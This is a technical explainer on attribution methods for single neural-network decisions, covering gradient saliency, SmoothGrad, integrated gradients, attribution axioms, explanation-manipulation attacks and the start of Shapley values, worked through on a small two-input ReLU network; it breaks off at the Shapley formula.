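# Explaining single decisions of deep neural networks: gradients, relevance propagation and rate-distortion methods

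## What counts as an explanation of one network output

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Training sets these constants so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. After training the constants no longer change, and a computer can evaluate the function on any new input. All the arithmetic behind a single output is therefore available, but it is useless to a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, because it may involve millions of multiplications, none of which corresponds to anything the doctor would recognise.

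Researchers have proposed dozens of methods that condense this arithmetic into one number per input feature (a pixel, a word, a blood value), with large numbers for the features that mattered. The methods often give conflicting results for the same output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of this disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see, and conclude that no method is free of assumptions. A more basic reason for the disagreement is that "which features mattered" can mean at least three different things.

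### The network, the score and the attribution

The building block of a network is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the result. Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, names the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as by far the most widely used activation function:

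ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU neuron passes a positive sum on unchanged and outputs 0 otherwise. Neurons sit in layers, and in a feed-forward network values travel in one direction only, from the input towards the output. With three layers the whole function is

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the list of d input features, the W's are matrices of weights, the b's are lists of biases, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. Deeper networks repeat the pattern. Kutyniok notes that different arrangements of neurons can produce exactly the same function, so mathematicians sometimes distinguish a network's architecture from the function it computes. This distinction matters a good deal for explanations.

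A classifier usually has one output per class. The score is the single real number being explained, normally the output for one class before the softmax. The softmax is the final step, which turns all the class outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. After it, a change in the evidence for "ship" also changes the probability of "car", which makes it harder to explain the output for "car" alone. Some papers explain the probability instead.

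An attribution is a vector φ(f, x, x′) with one entry φᵢ for each feature xᵢ, for one score f at one input x. Here x′ is a comparison input, which only some methods need. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that a definition this broad also admits rules that do not track importance. A rule that returned a random number for each feature would qualify. An attribution describes the function f, and using it to infer the causes of a disease seen in a scan requires further assumptions about how the data arose.

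### Response, division and sufficiency

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to a decision for a given example. This definition depends on what it means for a feature to contribute.

One reading concerns response: how does the score change when a feature changes slightly? The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures this, as the rate at which f moves when xᵢ moves and the other features stay where they are. Gradient sensitivity uses these derivatives, or their squares or absolute values, as the attribution. Montavon and colleagues point out what the squares add up to:

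Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² = ‖∇f(x)‖²

The right-hand side is the squared length of the gradient, the vector of all the partial derivatives. It does not contain the score f(x). For a network that detects cars, they write, sensitivity addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than the simpler question "what makes this image a car?".

A plainer kind of explanation divides the score among the features. The shares must add up to the score, or to its difference from the score at a comparison input. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all do this, by different rules. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a scooter to show how dividing the score differs from measuring its sensitivity to each pixel. Pixels of empty street have high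 sensitivity because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the scooter score. But the empty street is hardly evidence for a scooter, and LRP assigns the relevance to the scooter itself.

On a third reading, an explanation is a set of features that, held at their actual values, are enough to fix the score whatever values the others take. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen et al., 2019) builds on this idea. The method keeps a set S of features, fills in the rest at random, and counts S as relevant if the score stays nearly constant on average. The distortion, half the expected squared change in the score, measures how far S falls short of fixing it. A rate-distortion explanation (RDE) is a small set with low distortion, though the practical algorithm relaxes the set to a number between 0 and 1 for each feature.

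The three readings can disagree even for a linear function. For example, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ has a score of 2 at the input (0, 2). The squared derivatives are 9 and 1, so the score is more sensitive to x₁. Dividing the score into its two summands, as Samek and colleagues do in the linear case, gives 0 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, which reverses the ranking. The third reading can be tested by holding one feature fixed while the other takes any value from 0 to 2. Holding x₂ at 2 lets the score range from 2 to 8, while holding x₁ at 0 keeps it between 0 and 2. x₁ therefore fixes the score more closely, even though the division gave it 0. None of these results is wrong. The zero value of x₁ helps keep the score low, and whether that counts as a contribution depends on what one wants to know.

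### Taking a feature away

Removing a feature and observing how the score changes is a more direct experiment than any of these. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 explanation methods that use some version of this experiment. They connect the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a circumstance is present with one that lacks only that circumstance.

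A network with d inputs cannot run on d − 1 of them, so a missing value has to be replaced. The replacement usually comes from a reference input x′, often called the baseline, against which the score is compared. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using a baseline by the way people assign blame, which implicitly compares what happened with what would have happened without the cause. It recommends a baseline that carries no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) leaves the choice to domain knowledge. For handwritten digits it uses all zeros, because zero is the background of those images. For DNA it uses the background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffles the original sequence several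 times and averages the results. These choices are sensible, but others are possible. Black is a natural baseline for a white digit on a black background, but much less so for a photograph of a black cat, where black is part of the object.

With a reference input in hand, the leave-one-out score of feature i is

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Instead of a single reference input, one can draw the replacement values from a probability distribution, called a reference distribution, and average over the draws. The explanation then doesn't depend on a single reference point, but one has to choose how to draw the values. They can be independent of the features that stay, or they can follow the distribution of the missing features given the ones that stay. Independent draws are easy to make but can produce inputs unlike anything in the data. For example, if two features are always equal in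 reality, replacing only one of them can create an impossible input. Conditional draws avoid this problem, and Covert and colleagues argue that they are the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability, but they require estimating the conditional distribution, which is hard in high dimensions.

### The axioms

Good attributions are hard to tell from bad ones. If a heatmap for a photograph of a butterfly highlights the leaf underneath, the method may be wrong, or the network may really rely on leaves. Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical tests they could think of separated errors of the method from errors of the model or artefacts of altering the data. So they turned to axioms, which are properties that one can state in advance and prove or refute for a given method.

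Completeness requires the attributions to account for the whole difference between the score and the score at the reference:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to f(x) − f(x′), so they have the same unit as the score, and an attribution of 0.2 means 0.2 of score. This is useful when the score itself is used as a number, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that estimates insurance premiums. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) states the version for a reference distribution, which replaces f(x′) with the expected score E[f(X)].

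Conservation is the corresponding bookkeeping rule for methods that pass relevance backward through the network. Write Rⱼ for the relevance of neuron j in one layer and Rₖ for that of neuron k in the next layer up. Then

Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ = … = f(x)

with any share that the biases keep counted in the sums. The attraction is that no relevance appears or disappears on the way down, and Montavon and colleagues compare it to the conservation of current at the nodes of an electrical circuit. Sarpong and Commey list conservation as implying completeness. That holds if the score at the reference is zero and the biases keep nothing; otherwise the two totals can differ.

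The sensitivity axiom covers the case where input and reference differ in one place only:

if xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j ≠ i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then φᵢ ≠ 0

If only one input feature changes and the network's output changes too, an explanation should give that feature a non-zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues derive this axiom from completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the change in output. Strictly, the derivation also requires unchanged features to receive zero attribution, because a method could otherwise satisfy completeness by attributing the whole change to one of them.

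The dummy axiom protects against another kind of bystander, the feature that the function ignores everywhere:

if f(z) never changes with zᵢ, at any input z, then φᵢ = 0

Without it, an explanation could blame a feature that has no influence on any output. (The names are a trap here. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property "Sensitivity(b)", and Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, call it plain "Sensitivity".)

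Linearity concerns combinations of models. For any two functions f and g and any numbers a and b,

φ(af + bg, x, x′) = a φ(f, x, x′) + b φ(g, x, x′)

Many systems average the outputs of several networks, and one would expect the attributions for that average to equal the average of the individual networks' attributions, as the linearity axiom requires. The axiom also means that doubling a score doubles its attributions.

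Even mild-looking axioms leave little choice of attribution when combined. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider a function that depends on a single feature. The dummy axiom assigns zero to every other feature, and completeness then assigns the entire difference f(x) − f(x′) to the remaining one, so the two axioms fully determine the attribution. They find this combination too restrictive and keep only linearity in their own framework. But it is hard to see what other attribution one could want for a function of one feature, so the case against the axioms has to come from functions where features interact.

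That leaves implementation invariance. If two networks compute the same function, they must receive the same attributions:

if f(z) = g(z) for every input z, then φ(f, x, x′) = φ(g, x, x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues want this axiom because training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on arbitrary details such as the starting values, and credit for an output should not depend on those details. Methods that use only the values of f or its derivatives satisfy the axiom automatically. It constrains only methods that work through the hidden neurons, where the "f" in φ(f, x, x′) has to mean the wiring as well as the function. A reader who wants to know how this particular network reached its output might reasonably not want the axiom.

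### A network with two inputs

The smallest useful test case has two features, each between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The score rises with the sum of the features until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this kind to illustrate saturation, where the inputs have already brought the score to its maximum. The input to explain is x = (1, 0.5). Its features sum to 1.5, so the score is 1. The reference input is (0, 0), where the score is 0.

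Two small ReLU networks compute this function. Implementation A has one hidden neuron, which computes how far the sum falls short of 1, and the output is 1 minus that shortfall. Implementation B has two hidden neurons. One computes the sum, the other computes the excess over 1, and the output is the first minus the second.

| | Implementation A | Implementation B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
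| Biases | 1 in the hidden neuron, 1 at the output | −1 in the second hidden neuron |
| Sums entering the ReLUs at (1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Hidden activations at (1, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Score | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |

A and B are the same function on the unit square. Write­ing s for x₁ + x₂, when s is at most 1, A gives 1 − (1 − s) = s and B gives s − 0 = s. When s is above 1, A gives 1 − 0 = 1 and B gives s − (s − 1) = 1. They differ on the rest of the plane wherever s is negative, because A still returns s while B returns 0.

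Replacing x₁ by 0 gives f(0, 0.5) = 0.5, so the leave-one-out score of x₁ against zero is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Replacing x₂ by 0 gives f(1, 0) = 1, so the leave-one-out score of x₂ is 0. The two scores add up to 0.5, although f differs from its value at the reference by 1. The sum falls short because the features overlap. x₁ alone reaches the ceiling, so removing x₂ changes nothing, and when x₁ is removed, x₂ still keeps f at 0.5. At the input (1, 1), which Shrikumar and colleagues use, either feature alone reaches the ceiling, so both leave-one-out scores are 0 even though f is 1.

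The figures change if the replacement values are drawn from the uniform distribution on the square instead of being set to zero. With x₂ held at 0.5 and x₁ drawn at random, the average score is 0.875, so the leave-one-out score of x₁ drops to 0.125, while that of x₂ remains 0. The expected score over the whole square is 5/6, so under completeness the attributions would sum to 1/6, compared with 1 for the zero reference.

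Leave-one-out scores depend only on the values of f, so they are the same for A and B. But a rule that passes the score back through the hidden neurons works with one inactive neuron in A and two active neurons with opposite effects in B.

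## Gradients: how the output responds to small changes

Gradient sensitivity uses only the derivatives of the score, so implementations A and B get the same attribution at (1, 0.5). Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the method for classifiers in general. For a model that predicts the probability p(x) of one of two classes, their explanation is the gradient

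η(x) = ∇p(x) = (∂p/∂x₁, …, ∂p/∂x_d)

A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability. For classifiers that output only a label, Baehrens and colleagues fit a smooth probability model to the labels and differentiate that instead.

Their largest application was a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Epoxides, a class of chemical group, generally make a molecule mutagenic. The derivative for epoxides was positive for almost all the non-steroids that contained one, but slightly negative for almost all the steroids that did. Toxicologists already knew that epoxides don't have this effect in steroids, but the method was not given that information. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden the exception.

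Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to image networks. They start from a linear score, wᵀx + b, where the size of each weight is an obvious measure of its pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives at x₀. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour channels. They also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition challenge. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though their network was trained without bounding boxes. This is decent evidence that large derivatives tend to fall on the object, but a separate colour-segmentation step helped to find its outline.

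### Computing the derivatives

Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, computes all d derivatives in one backward pass. It applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting with a derivative of 1 at the output. Let neuron j receive the sum zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ + bⱼ and output aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ). Then

∂f/∂zⱼ = ∂f/∂aⱼ if zⱼ > 0, and 0 otherwise

∂f/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ∂f/∂zⱼ

During backpropagation, a ReLU therefore passes the derivative back unchanged if the neuron was active and sets it to zero if it was inactive.

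In implementation A at (1, 0.5), the sum entering the hidden neuron is −0.5, so the gate is closed and the gradient is (0, 0). In B both gates are open. One neuron contributes +1 to the derivative with respect to each input and the other contributes −1, so they cancel and the gradient is also (0, 0).

Below the ceiling, the derivatives are nonzero, but their squares still reflect little about the size of the score. At (0.2, 0.3) the score is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the squared derivatives sum to 2. At (0.1, 0.1) the score is only 0.2, but the sum is still 2. In both cases the sum equals ‖∇f‖², as in the identity that Montavon and colleagues point out. The squares also violate the linearity axiom, since doubling f doubles the score but quadruples every squared derivative.

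### Multiplying by the input

Gradient×input brings the value of the feature back in:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For some networks the estimate is exact. If a ReLU network has no biases, then f(tx) = t f(x) for every t ≥ 0, because scaling the input scales every layer. Differentiating both sides with respect to t, and then setting t = 1, gives

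Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x)

so the attributions sum to the score. (On such networks the basic rule of LRP gives the same attributions, as Sarpong and Commey note.)

With biases there is a second term. For any ReLU network, at any input where the derivatives exist,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ

where k runs over all the biases. At (0.2, 0.3) gradient×input gives (0.2, 0.3), which accounts for the whole score of 0.5. At (1, 0.5) it gives (0, 0), and the whole score of 1 is in the bias term. In A it comes from the output bias. In B it comes from the bias of −1 in the second hidden neuron, whose derivative is also −1. Neither fact would help someone who wanted to know about x₁ and x₂.

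In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) raise two more practical objections to multiplying the gradient by the input. If black has the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The product also often looks sharper than the gradient alone, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph itself.

The choice between the gradient and gradient×input can change an explanation greatly. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos, and compared attributions at 500 states. The plain gradients' correlations with gradient×input and several versions of LRP lay between −0.08 and 0.02. Comparing only the sizes of the attributions, without their signs, raised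 the correlations to at most 0.35. They add that rescaling the inputs changes the meaning of the product. After the usual subtraction of each variable's mean, zero represents the average state, so gradient×input explains a departure from average conditions.

### Saturation

At (1, 0.5), f = 1, but both methods give (0, 0) because the score is saturated and small changes to the input don't affect it. This violates the sensitivity axiom, since replacing x₁ alone by 0 would reduce the score to 0.5, yet x₁ gets an attribution of zero.

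Baehrens and colleagues had already described the problem in 2009. In their example, three clusters of points lie side by side, with the middle cluster in one class and the outer two in the other. The class probability is at its maximum at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though the horizontal position decides the class. They use second derivatives to solve this. The function curves most in the horizontal direction, which identifies the relevant feature but not a sign, since moving left and moving right have the same effect.

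Second derivatives help at a rounded peak in the output but not on a plateau. They also don't help with ReLU networks, because these are piecewise linear and have zero second derivatives wherever those derivatives exist. Integrated gradients deal with a plateau by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference input to the input being explained, so the average includes the slope leading up to the plateau.

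### Erratic gradients in deep networks

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. The network may really depend on those pixels, a possibility that Smilkov and colleagues take seriously. Alternatively, the derivatives may fluctuate so much between nearly identical inputs that their values at one exact input mean very little.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied such fluctuations in simple networks with random weights and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. Each network took one number as input and returned one number. The researchers computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, with similar values at neighbouring inputs, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which the value at one input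 doesn't help predict the value at the next.

The cause is in the way gradients add up. A derivative in a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, provided that every neuron along it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input activates half of the neurons in each layer, and that a typical pair of inputs has a quarter of them active in common. Over L layers, a fraction (1/2)ᴸ of the paths is then open for one input, while only (1/4)ᴸ is open for both. Of the paths that matter at the first input, the share that also matters at the second is

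(1/4)ᴸ ÷ (1/2)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ

and this is the correlation between the two gradients. For 24 layers it is about 1 in 17 million.

Architecture can greatly slow the decay. Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. With these connections and the usual rescaling of activations, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. If each layer's own contribution is also scaled down to a tenth, the predicted correlation for a 100-layer network is 0.7. Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a "looks linear" choice of starting weights, which prevents shattering even without skip connections.

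They were studying training, and their theorems apply to untrained networks. They expect shattering to decrease as a network learns, but Smilkov and colleagues found a milder version in a trained image classifier. They moved one photograph a very short distance in a random direction. The first and last images looked identical, and the network classified every image in between correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially along the way. This shows that the effect can persist after training, but one pixel in one image is not enough to measure how common it is.

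### SmoothGrad

For a network that someone has already trained, the available remedy is to average. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times and takes the mean of the gradients:

φ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

where the entries of each εₖ are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Baehrens and colleagues had suggested something similar in an appendix, the mean of the gradients in a box around the input, to reduce the influence of outliers in the training data.

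On implementation A the average has a closed form when n is large. The gradient is (1, 1) wherever x₁ + x₂ < 1 and (0, 0) wherever the sum exceeds 1. Each entry of the average is therefore the probability that the noisy sum falls below 1. With σ = 0.25, the noisy sum has mean 1.5 and variance 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so its standard deviation is 0.354. The ceiling lies 0.5 below the mean, which is 0.5/0.354 = 1.414 standard deviations, and

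P(noisy sum < 1) = Φ(−1.414) ≈ 0.079

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. SmoothGrad gives (0.079, 0.079).

So averaging does escape the plateau, because some of the noisy inputs land on the slope. The size of the answer, however, depends heavily on σ:

| Noise σ | Each entry, implementation A | Each entry, implementation B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
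| 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 0.25 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.223 |

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range, which here means σ between 0.1 and 0.2. The attribution varies by a factor of nearly 200 across these values of σ. The two features always receive equal attributions because f depends only on their sum, whereas their leave-one-out scores were 0.5 and 0.

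In the last row of the table, where σ = 0.5, the results for A and B differ because the noise sometimes makes the sum negative, and A and B are different functions for negative sums. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such sampling outside the valid input range as a general flaw of SmoothGrad that adds its own noise to the map, and reports that up to 12.62% of samples fell outside the range in its experiment. In the two-input example, just over half of the noisy inputs fall outside the square at σ = 0.25, because x₁ = 1 is on its edge. Discarding them would raise each entry from 0.079 to about 0.13.

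The evidence for SmoothGrad on real images is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked at a random sample of 200 images and judged its maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. They saw little further improvement beyond about 50 noisy copies. They had no ground truth to check the maps against, and they acknowledge that the sharpening may have a different cause from the one they propose. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) is a later attempt to explain theoretically why adding noise can remove noise from the maps. It also covers two newer methods of the same type, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad.

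The average of the gradients that SmoothGrad computes is the gradient of the averaged function E[f(x + ε)]. A coherent map may therefore correctly explain a smoothed version of the network rather than the unsmoothed network that made the decision.

### Changing the map without changing the prediction

If gradients can differ between nearly identical inputs, someone can search for the input with the map they want. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) first demonstrated that small changes to an image can disrupt its explanation map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. Writing h for the map, h* for the target and F for the network's full output, they used gradient descent to find a changed image x̃ that minimises

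‖h(x̃) − h*‖² + γ ‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second, with weight γ, holds the output in place. ReLU networks need one extra trick. Their second derivatives are zero, so gradient descent has nothing to follow, and Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU during the search by a smooth curve called the softplus:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

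A large β makes the curve nearly indistinguishable from a ReLU. They then test the finished image on the original network.

The experiments applied the attack to 100 random images for each of six explanation methods, including gradient×input, integrated gradients and LRP. In one example, an altered photograph of a dog produced the explanation map of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the output typically changed by about a thousandth. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, so a doctor who relied on such a map would have no way of noticing the manipulation.

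They explain the attack by the shape of the surface formed by all inputs with the same score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot without changing the score. The surface has the sharpest possible bend for the function max(x₁, x₂), which a ReLU network can compute as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for positive inputs. The gradient is (1, 0) at (0.501, 0.5) and (0, 1) at (0.5, 0.501). The score is 0.501 at both points, but all the importance has moved from the first feature to the second.

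For softplus networks Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let p and q be nearby inputs with the same score, let d(p, q) be the length of the shortest route between them along the surface, and let n be the gradient rescaled to length 1. Then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

where λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface nearby and C depends on the weights. The theorem requires that the gradient doesn't come too close to zero. A smaller β gives a lower limit on how far the map can turn, hence their remedy, β-smoothing: keep the trained weights, replace every ReLU by a softplus with β around 1, and compute the explanation from that network. For the maximum function with β = 1, the gradient at (0.501, 0.5) becomes (0.50025, 0.49975), and at the other point the two entries swap. The jump has practically vanished.

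In experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, β-smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated images. It also resisted attackers who knew about the smoothing much better than the unsmoothed methods did, though not perfectly. SmoothGrad performed about as well but took more computation, since it needs a separate pass for every noisy copy. The two methods are closely related. For a single ReLU neuron, they prove that averaging its gradient over a certain bell-shaped noise distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus.

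β-smoothing has a cost that the bound doesn't mention, which is that it breaks implementation invariance. ReLU(z) and 2·ReLU(z/2) are the same function, but their softplus versions are not. With β = 1, smoothing implementation A gives (0.378, 0.378) at (1, 0.5). If the hidden neuron is first rewritten in the second form, which changes no output anywhere, the result is (0.438, 0.438).

### Changing the network without changing its predictions

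Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, leave the input alone and alter the network. A classifier's outputs before the softmax are called logits. Take the logits f₁, …, f_C and add the same function g(x) to every one of them. The softmax probability of class i becomes

e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

because the factor e^g cancels. Every prediction is the same as before, for every input. But the gradient of logit i is now ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be anything.

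For example, suppose a two-class network has the logits f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) and 0. At (1, 0.5) the first class has probability 0.73 and the gradient of its logit is (0, 0). Adding g(x₁, x₂) = 5x₂ to both logits leaves the probability at 0.73 but changes the gradient to (0, 5). Implementation invariance does not rule this out, because the logit is now a different function. Ordinary training on the predicted probabilities does not directly constrain g, because the loss is the same for every g.

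One remedy is to explain a quantity in which g cancels, such as the probability, its logarithm or the difference between two logits. For removal tests, Srinivas and Fleuret similarly recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in the logit. However, a probability also depends on the other classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when they generated typical images of a class. The gradient of a probability is still not fully trustworthy, since Srinivas and Fleuret also construct cases where two networks have nearly the same loss but very different loss gradients.

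Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet they often highlight the right object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also behaves like the logarithm of a probability density for images of its class, and ordinary training happens to bring this density close to the true density of those images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, training that improved this match made the gradient maps more structured and explanatory, while training that worsened it had the opposite effect. If this explanation is right, a good-looking map may show more about what images of the class look like than about how the network tells the classes apart.

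Even without a softmax, two models can also give the same scores on all real data and have different gradients. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) notes that real data occupy only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. A model's scores on that surface determine its derivatives along the surface, but the derivatives at right angles to it can take any value. For example, if two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, then f and f + 100(x₁ − x₂) agree on every real input, but their gradients differ by (100, −100). The owner of a biased model could use this to hide the model's reliance on a sensitive feature. Keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface would prevent this, but it requires knowing where the surface is.

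### What the gradient guarantees

None of these failures makes the gradient wrong about the quantity that defines it. Wherever f is differentiable,

f(x + δ) = f(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + r(δ)

and the error r(δ) shrinks faster than the length of δ. For a ReLU network the error is exactly zero as long as the change doesn't switch any neuron on or off. At (1, 0.5) the nearest point where that happens is on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, at a distance of 0.354. Any shorter change leaves the score at exactly 1, so (0, 0) is the correct answer for all of them. Setting x₁ to 0 is a change of length 1, and the guarantee doesn't reach that far. The gradient alone gives no indication of where it ends, and in a deep network with erratic derivatives it may end very close to the input. Conclusions about larger changes need further assumptions, which is the subject of the hypothesis-testing theorem discussed with the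 axioms.

Users sometimes care about the effect of small changes. Weather forecasters, for example, have long used adjoint sensitivity to compute how an error in today's measurements would affect tomorrow's forecast. Higgs and colleagues point out that this is the same derivative as the gradient of a neural network. Higgs and colleagues knew the equations of the Lorenz system, so they could compare their network's derivatives with the true ones. The network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data, but its sensitivities could be furthest from the physical values where its forecasts were best. The gradient reliably shows how this network responds to a small change in its input, but the atmosphere may respond differently.

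## Integrated gradients and Shapley values: dividing a difference from a reference input

At (1, 0.5) the gradient is zero because the score has reached its maximum. The score is 0 at the reference input (0, 0), so it must rise somewhere between the two points, where the gradient is not zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed alongside their axioms, add up the gradient along the whole line from the reference to the input.

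### Adding up the gradient along a line

The line from x′ to x consists of the points x′ + t(x − x′), where t runs from 0 to 1. When t grows by a small amount dt, feature i changes by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dt, which changes the score by about ∂f/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dt. The method credits this change to feature i and adds up all the small changes:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Completeness has a short proof. Let h(t) be the score at the point x′ + t(x − x′). By the chain rule,

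h′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ

and the fundamental theorem of calculus then gives

Σᵢ φᵢ = ∫₀¹ h′(t) dt = h(1) − h(0) = f(x) − f(x′)

A ReLU network has kinks where the derivatives don't exist, but a line normally crosses them at isolated points, which don't affect the integral.

The method also satisfies the other axioms. If f does not depend on a feature, the derivative with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, and so is the feature's attribution. Derivatives and integrals are both linear, so the attributions are linear in f. The method uses only the derivatives of f, so implementations A and B get the same result. If the input differs from the reference in only one feature, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for all the others, so the feature that differs receives the whole difference in output.

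In the two-input example with reference (0, 0), the line passes through the points (t, 0.5t). Their features sum to 1.5t, which reaches the ceiling at t = 2/3. The gradient is (1, 1) before that point and (0, 0) after it, so

φ = (1 · 2/3, 0.5 · 2/3) = (2/3, 1/3)

and the attributions sum to the score of 1. With reference (1, 0), the line passes through (1, 0.5t), where the sum never falls below 1. The gradient is zero all the way and the attribution is (0, 0). This is also correct, because the score is 1 at both ends and there is no difference to divide.

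A computer approximates the integral by averaging over m evenly spaced points. With m = 20 and reference (0, 0), 13 of the points lie below the ceiling, and the result is (0.65, 0.325), which sums to 0.975. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is too far from the true difference.

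This check can't detect one problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that the integral doesn't exist if the line runs along a kink, as it does for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The same happens in the running example if the input is (0, 1) and the reference is (1, 0), since the features then sum to exactly 1 along the line. Software typically sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, so it would return (0, 0) for implementation A and (−1, 1) for implementation B. Both sum to the correct difference of 0. Implementation invariance therefore holds only where the derivatives exist, although real data will rarely produce such a line.

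Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to networks for images, text and chemistry. The most convincing result was the discovery of a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms received identical attributions although they had different neighbours, because the architecture didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms and so couldn't tell these atoms apart. In a question classifier, the attributions showed that the word "charles" pushed the prediction towards a yes/no question because of an accidental pattern in the data.

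### Shapley values

Game theorists had studied a similar problem long before. Several players produce something together and have to divide the proceeds. Let v(S) be what a group S of players can produce without the others. Lloyd Shapley's solution, from 1953, lets the players join one at a time, pays each player the increase that their arrival brings, and averages over all possible orders. With d players this gives

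φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

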